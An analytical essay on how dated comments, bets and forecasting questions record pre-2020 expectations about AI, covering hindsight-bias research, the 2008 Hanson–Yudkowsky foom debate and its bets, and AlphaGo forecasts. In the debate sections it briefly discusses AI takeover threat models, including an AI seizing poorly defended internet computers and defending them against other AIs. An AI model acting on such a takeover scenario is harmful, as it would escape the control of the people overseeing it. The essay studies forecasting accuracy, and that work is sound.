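# What comments, bets, forecasting questions and grant write-ups from before 2020 record about expectations of AI

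## Why dated records are better evidence than memory

From the mid-2000s to 2019, a fairly small circle of bloggers, economists, AI researchers and grant-makers argued in public about what advanced artificial intelligence would do to the world. They wrote on blogs and forums, bet money on their views, posted forecasts on the website Metaculus and published their reasons for giving grants. Much of the argument concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and the "takeoff" from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Pessimists thought advanced AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, and optimists doubted it. Neither label indicates how soon a person expected AGI.

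Five people appear repeatedly in the records. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that an AI could go from weak to overwhelming very quickly and that this would probably end badly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected gradual change, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Bryan Caplan, another economist there who likes to settle arguments with public bets, made one with Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff after Hanson. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which funded OpenAI in 2017.

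People who took part in these arguments now disagree about what they and their opponents expected. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. In the comments, one participant recalls being asked in 2018 or 2019 about fast takeoff, and answering that it was completely implausible for an AI to improve itself within days or months before anyone had built anything comparable. People now say they never meant that scenario as their actual prediction, only as something their model did not rule out. "Perhaps that's true, perhaps not," the commenter writes. Another commenter replies by citing a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky and reads it as openly undecided about speed, though focused mainly on the fastest cases.

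The first commenter offers a later reconstruction, an account given afterwards of what someone used to expect. The reply cites a contemporaneous record, a statement that its author made before knowing the outcome and whose date readers can check. Readers can open the 2008 paper and dispute the reply's interpretation of it, but they can't examine a memory from 2018 this way.

### What knowing the outcome does to memory

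Memory is private, and it is also subject to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to remember having thought it more likely than they did. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) puts the literature on it at more than 800 papers.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints Baruch Fischhoff's founding 1975 experiment on hindsight. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them to divide 100% among four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that named one of the outcomes as the true one, which was false for three of those groups. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while students who were told that the British won gave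 it 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who were told no outcome and 38.4% among those who were told that the Gurkhas won. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, the reported outcome gained probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

He then told students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. When he asked students to guess how others who had not been told the ending had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. The second result matters for arguments about AI, because people in those arguments describe their opponents' old expectations as freely as their own.

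The ending also changed which facts looked important. Students rated the relevance of the passage's remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. Those without an ending rated it 4.28, those who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An old argument about AI may well likewise seem more important once something it predicted has happened.

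*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published as a journal article in 1975) tested students' memory of their own predictions about President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. Before a trip, students gave a probability for each of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Nobody told them that they would see the list again. Between two weeks and six months later, the researchers asked them to recall the probabilities they had given, and only then asked which outcomes they believed had occurred.

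About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events that they believed had happened. For events that they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, a share that is hard to distinguish from chance. The upward shift seemed to become more common with time. It appeared in 84% of students when three to six months separated the two questionnaires, against 67% after two weeks, but with so few students the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. These show that an event a student had put at 30% was remembered as about 65% if the student believed it had happened, and about 26% if the student believed it had not. Some of the points behind the lines rest on five answers or fewer, so the gap between the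 two remembered figures is more reliable than either figure.

The students misremembered their first forecasts even though they had written them down. Others who had never filled in the first questionnaire made much the same errors when they reconstructed what they would have said. A written forecast therefore helps when somebody goes back and reads it.

The error also depended on what each student believed had happened, and the students often disagreed about that with one another and with the press. People who argue about AI have similar disagreements, for example about whether progress has been smooth or abrupt. If the result applies to them, they could honestly misremember the old debate in opposite directions.

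Some revision in hindsight is legitimate. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two of each have been drawn, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If the fifth ball turns out to be blue, the estimate should rise above 50%. Someone who now thinks large language models were always likely may have learned something in the same way, but it would be a mistake to report that revised estimate as what they thought at the time.

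Pooled estimates of hindsight bias are moderate. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average of d = 0.39, where d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. This means that an average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and called the effect small, at a correlation of r = 0.17, or roughly d = 0.35. Both found larger effects for quiz questions from almanacs, so real events such as the progress of AI belong at the lower end. The 2004 analysis also found no smaller effect in studies that tried to reduce the bias, which suggests that knowing about it protects people only weakly.

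FORRT's catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 experiment. One succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants and d = 0.60, and two failed, in 2024 and 2025. Evidence on people's memory of their own earlier judgments looks steadier. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found the bias using Fischhoff and Beyth's design. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people's memory of how confident they had been before a task shifted towards how well they then did (d = 0.36). In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome as less foreseeable after they learned of it, yet their memory of what they had expected moved towards it.

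None of these participants was an expert recalling a position they had defended in public for ten years. Such a position is probably easier to remember than fifteen guesses about Nixon, but the expert also has more reason to distort it. The experiments give a reason to check recollections about AI against any written records from the time, though they do not show that any particular recollection is wrong.

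A Brier score can show how much misremembering a forecast changes its apparent accuracy. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine a person who gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen and remembers having said 50%. The real forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, but the remembered one scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, though. If events given a 30% chance happen three times in ten, as they should, the average score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

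### What a useful record contains

A record first needs a date, preferably one that somebody other than the author can check, and text that nobody has changed since. It also needs a named author, because the dispute is about who expected what. A precise claim lets readers with opposite sympathies agree on whether it came true. A probability separates "likely" from "my model does not rule it out", which is the point at issue in the 2026 comment thread. A stake, in money or reputation, gives the author a reason to state what they actually believe. The forecast also has to cover the 2020s, since a forecast about 2100 cannot be checked yet.

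Few records have all of this, and an exact date can make a record seem more informative than it is. At 11:01 on 19 October 2021 Yudkowsky wrote, in a chat log by Christiano and Yudkowsky, that something had struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer", and linked to a tweet. The line shows that his view shifted toward Christiano's, though "iota" suggests only slightly. The record includes the time, author and wording, but no event that anyone could check later, and a reader who cannot open the tweet does not learn the subject.

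In June 2026, after somebody misreported his views, Scott Alexander set them out for future reference in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The first forecast will get a Brier score of 0.5625 if such a system arrives in time and 0.0625 if it does not. The post is far too late to show what anyone expected before 2020, and it isn't a bet, but it would be useful to have more statements like it from 2012.

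Readers can know exactly when something was written and still disagree about what it meant. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett reviewed what people at MIRI had said about the difficulty of specifying human values, and asked whether GPT-4's apparent grasp of instructions and moral limits should change their minds. Although anyone could read the old texts, he later added a note at the top to clarify that he was *not* accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values.

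The four main kinds of record are strong in different places.

| | Comment | Bet | Forecasting question | Grant write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Site's timestamp | Public announcement | Opening date and a dated history of forecasts | Publication date, which may trail the decision |
| Unchanged text | Author can often edit it | Each side has a reason to keep a copy | Moderators may clarify the wording | Organisation can revise its own page |
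| Author | Name or pseudonym | Two named parties | Mostly a crowd | Organisation, sometimes a named official |
| Claim | Often loose | Usually precise | Precise, with written criteria | Reasons and hopes, few testable events |
| Probability | Rare | Implied by the odds | Yes | Occasional |
| Stake | Reputation | Money and reputation | Points on the site | Money, spent whatever happens |
| Horizon | Often none | Fixed date | Fixed date | Often the length of the grant |

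A person who risks $100 to win $300 breaks even if the chance of winning is 100 / (100 + 300), or 25%. Taking the bet therefore shows that they think the chance is at least 25%, but not whether they think it is 30% or 90%. Bets on the end of the world need special terms, because nobody could collect the winnings afterward.

Forecasting questions are the most exact of the four, but they mostly record what a self-selected crowd thought, and little about what Yudkowsky or Hanson thought. Metaculus shows a community prediction, which aggregates its users' forecasts, and later publishes a resolution, its ruling on how the question came out. In a grant write-up, by contrast, an organisation gives its own views at length, with an eye to how its decision will look.

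Comments are by far the most numerous of these records, so anyone who searches thousands of them for a foolish or prophetic line will find one. The searcher already knows how things turned out, which is a problem whenever someone grades old statements. It helps when several kinds of record cover the same event. For AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, there is a forecast and a lost bet as well as the later accounts.

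### How the texts survive

Many of the earliest texts are no longer where they were first published. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated fast takeoff in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which both contributed. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts and the comments under them moved to the new forum LessWrong. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, LessWrong's guide to the exchange, directs new readers to an eBook that MIRI published in 2013. Separate copies are useful because a reader can compare them and notice if one was later changed.

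Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias*, one of the posts that moved, explains how people who know an answer overestimate how predictable it was. It credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, but their paper is about Nixon, and the experiment is in a paper Fischhoff wrote alone. A commenter, Sebastian_Hagen, queried the citation. The post still has the mistake, which is weak evidence that nobody has altered the text. The LessWrong copy shows the comment's age as "16y", so a reader who wants to place it before or after some event needs the full timestamp.

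Authors edit their posts, often for good reasons. The 2026 post on Yudkowsky's list originally said that he "is surrounded by other people who have predicted the rocket's trajectory pretty precisely". A commenter objected that this was basically true of Christiano alone. The author reworded the sentence, and someone later commented approvingly on the new version. The author also promised to remove a section after another objection. Later readers therefore see a different text from the one the first commenters answered. They can still read the old sentence because the objector quoted it.

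Web archives help with pages that change or disappear. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's research centre, once published a retelling of the Nixon experiment on its website, including the 84% figure. An archive of US government sites holds a copy, and the copy's address includes the capture date, 16 October 2004. A capture proves that the text existed by that day, but not when it was written or what the page looked like a month later. Two captures with identical wording, one on each side of an event, are much better evidence that nobody rewrote the page in between. If an author deleted a comment before any archive copied it, only what other people quoted in their replies is left.

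## The 2008 Overcoming Bias debate and the bets that came out of it

In November and December 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could suddenly pull away from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI good enough at designing AI would use each improvement to itself to make the next, and might pass from below human ability to far above it before anyone else caught up. Hanson expected AI to spread as earlier technologies had, with many groups copying and building on one another's work. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railroad.

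MIRI's eBook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, contains the posts, comments the debaters left under them, a debate the two men held in person in 2011, and a technical report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013. A quotation from the book may therefore date from several years after the 2008 exchange, and one of the later verdicts cites a passage from this newer material.

### Engelbart, Cyc and leaky information

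Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of brains, farming or industry, and that farming was too low a standard.

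The next day Hanson described the person he thought had come closest to trying it. Douglas Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. On 15 November Hanson pointed out that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, that his team dispersed, and that its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Besides a few key insights, he wrote, most tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community". He asked why a small team of AI minds was a reasonable worry if UberTool was not.

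Yudkowsky commented on Hanson's post of 16 November that the difference between Engelbart and the first human brains was largely due to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. A better mouse does not make an engineer much cleverer, but an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools.

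Hanson's faith in many small contributions also led him to admire Cyc, the project Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In December 2008, in a post titled "I Heart Cyc" and the discussion of it, he argued that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible "well before AIs that can parse and use random human writings". He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models have since learned to use ordinary writing without Cyc, so he had the order wrong. This is probably the clearest mistake either man made in the 2008 exchange. The "pure fantasy" claim is harder to judge because people still disagree about what counts as human level, but it also looks much less plausible now.

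Hanson's wider view, that intelligence needs a great deal of content, has held up much better, although he was wrong about how a machine would acquire that content. Language models get their abilities from an enormous body of human writing, and for that reason one participant in a 2023 discussion of the debate judged that Hanson was right on this point.

The post of 16 November lists fifteen factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. One is "lumpy design", meaning that results vary more when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many small ones. Another is "info leaks", meaning that the more rivals can learn about each other's work, the more they copy the best of it and the smaller the lead. Hanson thought that information had been much leakier when farming and industry arrived than in earlier transitions, partly because of shared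 standards, and that this was a good sign. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but added that he expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists. He also pointed out that a single AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

Knowledge of how to build AI has spread a good deal between labs. Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that many labs had roughly equally good approaches and that none had managed to pull far ahead. What one system has learned passes less easily to another. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter said that developers mostly train new models from scratch, which they thought would have been very surprising on Hanson's view. Others replied that researchers can average the weights of closely related models, and that hobbyists were training small models on text from GPT-4.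 But Hanson's list concerns firms that copy each other, so the spread of knowledge between labs is a fairer test of it, and his view did well on that test.

Hanson revised the post while people were still arguing about it. He had first described the danger as an innovation that is "unfriendly" because it lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected in a single comment that he used the word for an AI's values and behaviour, so an AI more powerful than anyone else could still be perfectly Friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. He also wondered whether Hanson knew his position at all. Hanson apologised, reworded the sentence and later worked many of Yudkowsky's suggestions into the list. The eBook prints the new version, and readers can see the old wording only because Yudkowsky had quoted it.

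### How fast and how likely

Yudkowsky gave unusually exact figures on speed in a December 2008 post, "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." He explained there that he tries to ask which outcomes his understanding allows and which it forbids, rather than what will happen. He also introduced the "antiprediction", a claim that sounds daring only because people pay too much attention to a small part of the possibilities. His example is a man who tells a reporter that he has a fifty-fifty chance of winning the lottery, since he will either win or not. "You won't win" would sound like a bold forecast to him.

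He treats takeoff speed in the same way. Suppose an AI starts out on processors that run at 2 GHz, or 2 billion steps a second. Yudkowsky guesses that if it fooms at all, it will probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between those numbers is fairly narrow. At 2 GHz, 10¹⁵ steps take just under six days and 10¹⁹ take about 158 years. An AI that needs more than a century will lose to one that needs less time. He calls this a "pretty naive" version of the argument.

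It is naive in one important respect. The range he skips covers four powers of ten, and it looks narrow only if every power of ten is about equally likely, from the shortest physical interval to the age of the universe. People build the first AIs at human speed, which makes durations of months and years more likely than that assumption allows. A commenter on the thread similarly suggested that the growth leading up to the first genius-level AI might run on a human timescale, even if later growth did not.

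The commenter, Phil_Goetz6, also complained more broadly that Yudkowsky kept giving arguments that foom was possible and implying that they proved it was inevitable. Both sides of the 2026 argument over whether pessimists really predicted a fast takeoff could quote this post. Yudkowsky says he is discussing possibilities, but then says that any AI that fooms will probably take less than a week or lose to one that does. The fairest reading is that he expected a takeoff in days if there was a foom, and left open how likely a foom was.

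Goetz also remarked that he could not recall Hanson ever giving foom a probability above 5%. Hanson answered that he had put the chance of a single AI suddenly fooming and taking over the world, killing or enslaving everyone, below 1%. He added that even a 1% risk is serious. This is one of the few explicit probabilities in the exchange, and it excludes other routes to catastrophe, such as a disaster that many AIs cause over decades.

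### Ten dollars against a thousand

A bet also put a number on Yudkowsky's side of the debate. Under the same post, a commenter called Unknown predicted that somebody other than Yudkowsky would one day design a superintelligent AI "without paying any attention to Friendliness", that the world would not end, and that it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses. Yudkowsky asked whether Unknown expected money to be worth anything in that situation. If so, he offered to take $10 now and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true. Unknown agreed to send the $10, with a means of proving later who had sent it, and admitted that Yudkowsky's willingness to bet had caused a very small shift towards his position.

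Yudkowsky gains $10 for certain and loses $1,000 with probability p, the chance that everything Unknown described comes true. He breaks even when 1,000 × p = 10, or p = 1%. The bet therefore suggests that Yudkowsky thought p was at most 1% and Unknown thought it was at least 1%. The same arithmetic works for any prepaid bet, in which the person who doubts the catastrophe pays first and gets the money back with a premium if it doesn't happen.

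This leaves out time, and the bet has no date. Yudkowsky could invest the $10 while he waited. At 5% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $43 in 30 years or $115 in 50, so he would break even with p at 4.3% or 11.5%, respectively. Unknown expected a long wait, since one comment refers to Yudkowsky losing "20 or 30 years from now". Turning the stakes into a probability requires an assumption about when Yudkowsky expected superintelligence, and the terms of the bet don't include a date to base it on.

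The 1% also applies to a chain of events: somebody must build a superintelligence, that person must ignore Friendliness, and the world must survive. If Yudkowsky gave the first two steps a 50% chance together, a 1% ceiling on the whole chain means he gave survival at most a 2% chance once they had happened. If he gave the first two steps only 10%, he could have put survival as high as 10%. So he could have taken the bet because he was nearly sure of doom, or because he doubted that the situation would ever arise. Yudkowsky's question about money also matters, because a world that had survived such an event might be extremely rich. If $1,000 then mattered to him no more than $100 did when he made the bet, he would break even at a 10% chance for the whole chain, before any interest.

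A commenter, Ben Jones, asked how much time had to pass between the AI "coming to" and the end of the world, and what would count as an AI. Unknown suggested one week, because Yudkowsky seemed to think that was enough for a takeover, and proposed that the AI be clearly more intelligent than any human. A reader of the copy on LessWrong wondered how Unknown would ever prove that the designers had not been paying attention to Friendliness.

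In another Overcoming Bias thread, where commenters were discussing prediction markets, Yudkowsky offered to make at least one more bet of this kind, on tighter terms. The superintelligence had to dominate a human on any test of intelligence, its makers had to have built it "without worrying at all about Friendliness", and the Earth had to still exist afterwards. One commenter thought Yudkowsky could drop the last condition, since it would be enough for both bettors and the currency to survive.

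A commenter called D. Alex made the first bid, one cent. He thought there was a pretty high chance of an AI that could beat any one person on general tests of intelligence but could not improve itself exponentially. Someone else raised the bid to $20, which implies a probability of at least 2% for the whole chain. Another commenter was tempted but declined. He could not tell how far Yudkowsky's charitable intentions in 2008 would still bind Yudkowsky when he had to rule on the bet in 2030, and he wanted wording that a neutral third party could interpret. That was a good reason to decline, and the new terms still had no date.

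The original bet came up again on LessWrong, where Unknown wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, the "guaranteed result" of a superhuman AI that was not Friendly was the destruction of the world within a week. When somebody asked what guarantee that was, the answer was that $1,000 backed it. Another reader checked the link and replied that the bet did not mention a week. In Yudkowsky's post, a week was the time an AI might take to go from below human level to above it, not the time it would need to destroy the world.

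This reader also found the bet underspecified and asked the two bettors to clarify its terms in public. The reader asked whether attention to Friendliness included any attention to safety at all, or only a design whose goals people could trust however powerful the AI became, and whether "superhuman" meant smarter than people as they are now or smarter than people with whatever enhancements existed by then. Unknown answered that Yudkowsky had accepted the one-week limit by default because he had never contradicted it, and that a developer who merely kept the AI in a box would not have paid attention to Friendliness in Yudkowsky's sense.

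Unknown had made the bet and could link to the text, but still misreported odds of a hundred to one as a guarantee with a deadline. Someone who went back and read the thread corrected the mistake. Yudkowsky may well have believed something close to what Unknown attributed to him, since the post mentions a week and the odds suggest confidence, but he did not write it there or stake $1,000 on it.

### Emulations or AI built from scratch

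LessWrong keeps a registry of its members' bets, sorted by the year each is due, and this bet is listed under "Bets decided eventually". A smaller bet named a date and a source, so nobody had to ask what it meant. Yudkowsky bet a user called RolfAndreassen $25 that the 2014 *Review of Particle Physics* would contain no five-sigma evidence of any Higgs boson, the strength of evidence that physicists require for a discovery. The evidence appeared there, and Yudkowsky lost.

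The registry also has a bet between Yudkowsky and a user called MixedNuts, $100 in 2012 against $200 after inflation in 2112. The bet is on whether the Earth will still exist in its current form, with most humans not uploaded to computers, and with disease, old age, work and natural birth still around. Money doubles in a hundred years at 0.7% a year, so whoever took the $100 can expect to profit even if they are certain to lose, as long as their savings earn more than that above inflation. Although the bet has a date, its stakes mean that it gives almost no information about what its taker thought the world would look like in 2112.

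The other AI bet under "decided eventually" is between Hanson and Joshua Fox, another member, about brain emulations. An emulation, or em, is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to think as it does. In a November 2008 post, "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson introduced emulations as the AI scenario he understood best. That falls well short of a forecast that they would come first, since people often reason about the case they know best without thinking it the most likely. The bet is better evidence of what he expected. According to the registry's informal summary, $3,000 depends on whether AIs will be ems or built from scratch once non-biological general intelligence has most of the computing power.

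The summary does not give the odds or Hanson's side, though his writing on ems leaves little doubt that he bet on them. If the stakes were equal, he thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence would consist mainly of copied brains at that point. If they were unequal, the bet would show only that he thought ems more likely than the odds implied. The bet does not show when he expected any of this to happen.

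The stake follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which partly fixes a flaw in the Unknown bet. An inflation adjustment keeps up with prices but doesn't replace what the money could have earned in the meantime. A stake that rises with the stock market roughly does, so neither side gains much if the outcome takes twenty years longer than expected. Linking the stake to the index doesn't help if the event never happens.

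Language models make Hanson's side look weak. They learn from the writing of millions of people but don't copy anyone's brain, so on a natural reading they count as AI built from scratch. Christiano wrote in 2022 that nobody could settle the bet yet but that "the writing is on the wall". Hanson could still win under the bet's terms, because they depend on what machine intelligence looks like once it has most of the computing power, and emulations might in principle overtake other AI before then.

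### Who came off better

In 2021, in an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed that events since the debate had made him look better than Hanson. In a conversation published the same year, he said that reality had landed "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the spectrum between the two men. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs to start generalising and how fast such systems scale with more computing power.

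The 2008 posts support Yudkowsky on generality. Hanson expected progress to accumulate from many small contributions, and praised a project that entered knowledge by hand. Fairly simple, general methods that learn from raw text are much closer to what Yudkowsky was defending. But Yudkowsky also conceded that he could now imagine a system reaching somewhat beyond human level by scaling alone, without the "recursive self-improvement" that he had thought necessary and had offered Hanson as the reason to expect fast gains. In 2008 recursivity was his answer to the Engelbart example. If capability can rise quickly without it, he was at least partly wrong about what would drive the gains.

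*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, argues that a debate like this can't count towards a forecasting record. It says a record needs dated, precise forecasts with probabilities, and enough of them to rule out luck. It calls Yudkowsky's claim about the debate "post-hoc opinions" and compares him to a pundit who keeps warning of a recession and takes the credit whenever the market falls. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, from the same year, reviews a wider range of Yudkowsky's older predictions.

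The criticism is right about scoring, and it applies equally to anyone who declares Hanson the winner. The posts still have some use. Hanson's claim about Cyc has no probability or date, but people can agree that it failed because he said which of two things would happen first, and one of them has now happened. Most of what the two men wrote is vaguer than this claim.

Its author later added a link to a comment by Christiano, as evidence that Yudkowsky had not clearly won. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky looked unusually good and Hanson unusually bad on "overall optimism", by which he seems to mean optimism about how fast AI would progress. Yudkowsky also looked unusually good on general versus specialised engineering, where Hanson looked typical. But Christiano thought that other claims of Yudkowsky's, of comparable importance, looked quite bad. The debate had been about whether a small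 group could quickly take over the world. By 2022 AI projects cost billions of dollars and giant projects produced a growing share of the important results, and Christiano found the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI even more improbable than it had been in 2008.

Another commenter objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released the language model GPT-2, and that small teams often beat large ones in software. Christiano replied that far fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, and that it was very far from taking over the world. The commenter was right that a handful of people can build the best system of the year, but GPT-2 is no evidence that a small team could go on to dominate everyone else, which was the question in Hanson's UberTool posts.

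Elsewhere in 2022 Christiano cited Yudkowsky's view that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. He cited page 436 of the eBook and said Yudkowsky had expressed the view in many places. That page is in the transcript of the 2011 debate, so it doesn't show what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. Christiano mentioned the view in the same sentence as the lost Higgs bet, which he called an incorrect prediction, and readers disagreed about whether "incorrectly" applied to both. One had listed the small-group view among Yudkowsky's failed predictions, and another replied that Christiano had not called it one.

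Christiano criticized Hanson most harshly on timelines. Hanson had asked researchers in various fields how far they had come towards human level and whether progress was speeding up, and had extrapolated from their answers to roughly 300 years. Christiano called this method crazy and thought that many of the short-term forecasts it implied had already failed. Hanson ran the survey some years after the 2008 debate, so it is part of his general record rather than of the debate itself. The November 2008 posts about Engelbart and leaks are compatible with AI arriving in 30 years or in 300.

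The commenter in the 2023 discussion who gave Hanson the point on human content divided the credit in much the same way as Christiano. He or she gave Yudkowsky the obvious advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and gave Hanson the advantage on the importance of computing power, massive capital investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. Another participant doubted that Yudkowsky would have been surprised in 2008 to see more computing power bring gradually better results, since chess programs already worked that way. Hanson's share of the credit is easier to find in the early posts than Yudkowsky's. Hanson doubted that a company like UberTool, which keeps its tools to itself, could get far, and he expected rivals to copy one another. The posts about Engelbart contain much less about sheer computing power, and it would be hindsight to credit Hanson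 with forecasting billion-dollar training runs.

Nobody can yet score the question that started the debate, which was whether a single AI will take over the world. Hanson put the chance at under 1%, which would give a Brier score below 0.0001 if it never happens and above 0.98 if it does. He set no date, so his forecast can be scored only if a takeover happens.

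## AlphaGo, 2015–2017: a forecast, a lost bet and later accounts

Google's AI lab DeepMind built the program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional player and three-time European champion. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when it published a paper on the program in *Nature* and challenged Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Lee and AlphaGo played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, AlphaGo won every game except the fourth.

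The match matters to the argument about takeoff because an AI went from clearly below the best humans to clearly above them in a short time. Yudkowsky and Christiano were still arguing in 2021 about whether that should have surprised anyone. People had made forecasts, posted comments and bet money beforehand, so readers can check some of what the two men later claimed.

### What forecasters expected before the match

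On 22 December 2015, a Metaculus user opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). When it closed on 1 March 2016, the community prediction from 131 forecasters was 90%. Metaculus resolved it as yes on 15 March.

Under the question's title, a win over any professional counted, and it could come at any time in 2016, so that 90% is not a forecast that AlphaGo would beat Lee. AlphaGo had already beaten a professional when the question opened, but hardly anyone outside DeepMind knew, and that win did not count because it happened in 2015. After the January paper, forecasters knew that such a program existed and that it had a match in March.

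The page shows only the last community prediction, but the community's score gives a clue to the earlier ones. Metaculus uses a log score, where higher is better. For a question that resolves yes, the "baseline" version is 100 × log₂(2p), where p is the predicted probability, averaged over the time the question is open. A constant prediction of 50% scores 0, and a constant 90% scores about 85. The community scored −4.4, so its prediction must have been well below 50% for a good part of the time.

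A rough calculation puts the community's forecast before the paper came out at about 27%. The question was open for 70 days, 36 of them before the paper. Suppose the community held one probability until 27 January and 90% from then on. The last 34 days then contribute about 34 × 85 = 2,890 points, while the total has to be 70 × (−4.4) = −308. The first 36 days must therefore have averaged about −89 points, which corresponds to a forecast of 27%. If the community took a week or two to climb to 90%, the early forecast would be a little higher.

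In 2021, LessWrong commenters looked at the history of what was almost certainly this question and described a jump from roughly 20% to 90%. The average before the paper was probably somewhat above 20%, since a steady 20% would have given a score of about −27. Either way, forecasters thought in December that a win in 2016 was unlikely and changed their minds when they heard about Fan Hui.

One of the commenters warned against reading too much into the low number, because the question covered a single year. Someone who gives a breakthrough a 20% chance every year thinks it has about an even chance of arriving within three years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a well-known pessimist, had written in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that amateur-level Go programs were gaining about one dan, or rank, a year, and that at this rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. His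 estimate was about eight years too long.

Forecasts on the Lee match itself were more favourable to AlphaGo. The largest set comes from *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open that attracted 571 forecasters. The crowd was at 98% when the question closed early on 12 March, but AlphaGo had already won two games by then. One of the 2021 commenters reported that the crowd had been at 65% on 8 March, the day before the match, and fairly stable since early February. Metaculus users had given AlphaGo a 64% chance on a separate question about the match.

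Some of the superforecasters disagreed with the crowd. Jean-Pierre, a superforecaster on Good Judgment Open, gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of beating Lee, then lowered it to 5%. He put the chance that Lee would win all five games at 65% to 75%. He thought Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, who held the highest rank, 9-dan, yet Fan Hui had taken two games off AlphaGo. Chess computers had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while AlphaGo had about five months between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee. Jean-Pierre also relied on the commentary of Myungwan Kim, a professional player who thought the program would stop improving if it played mostly against itself.

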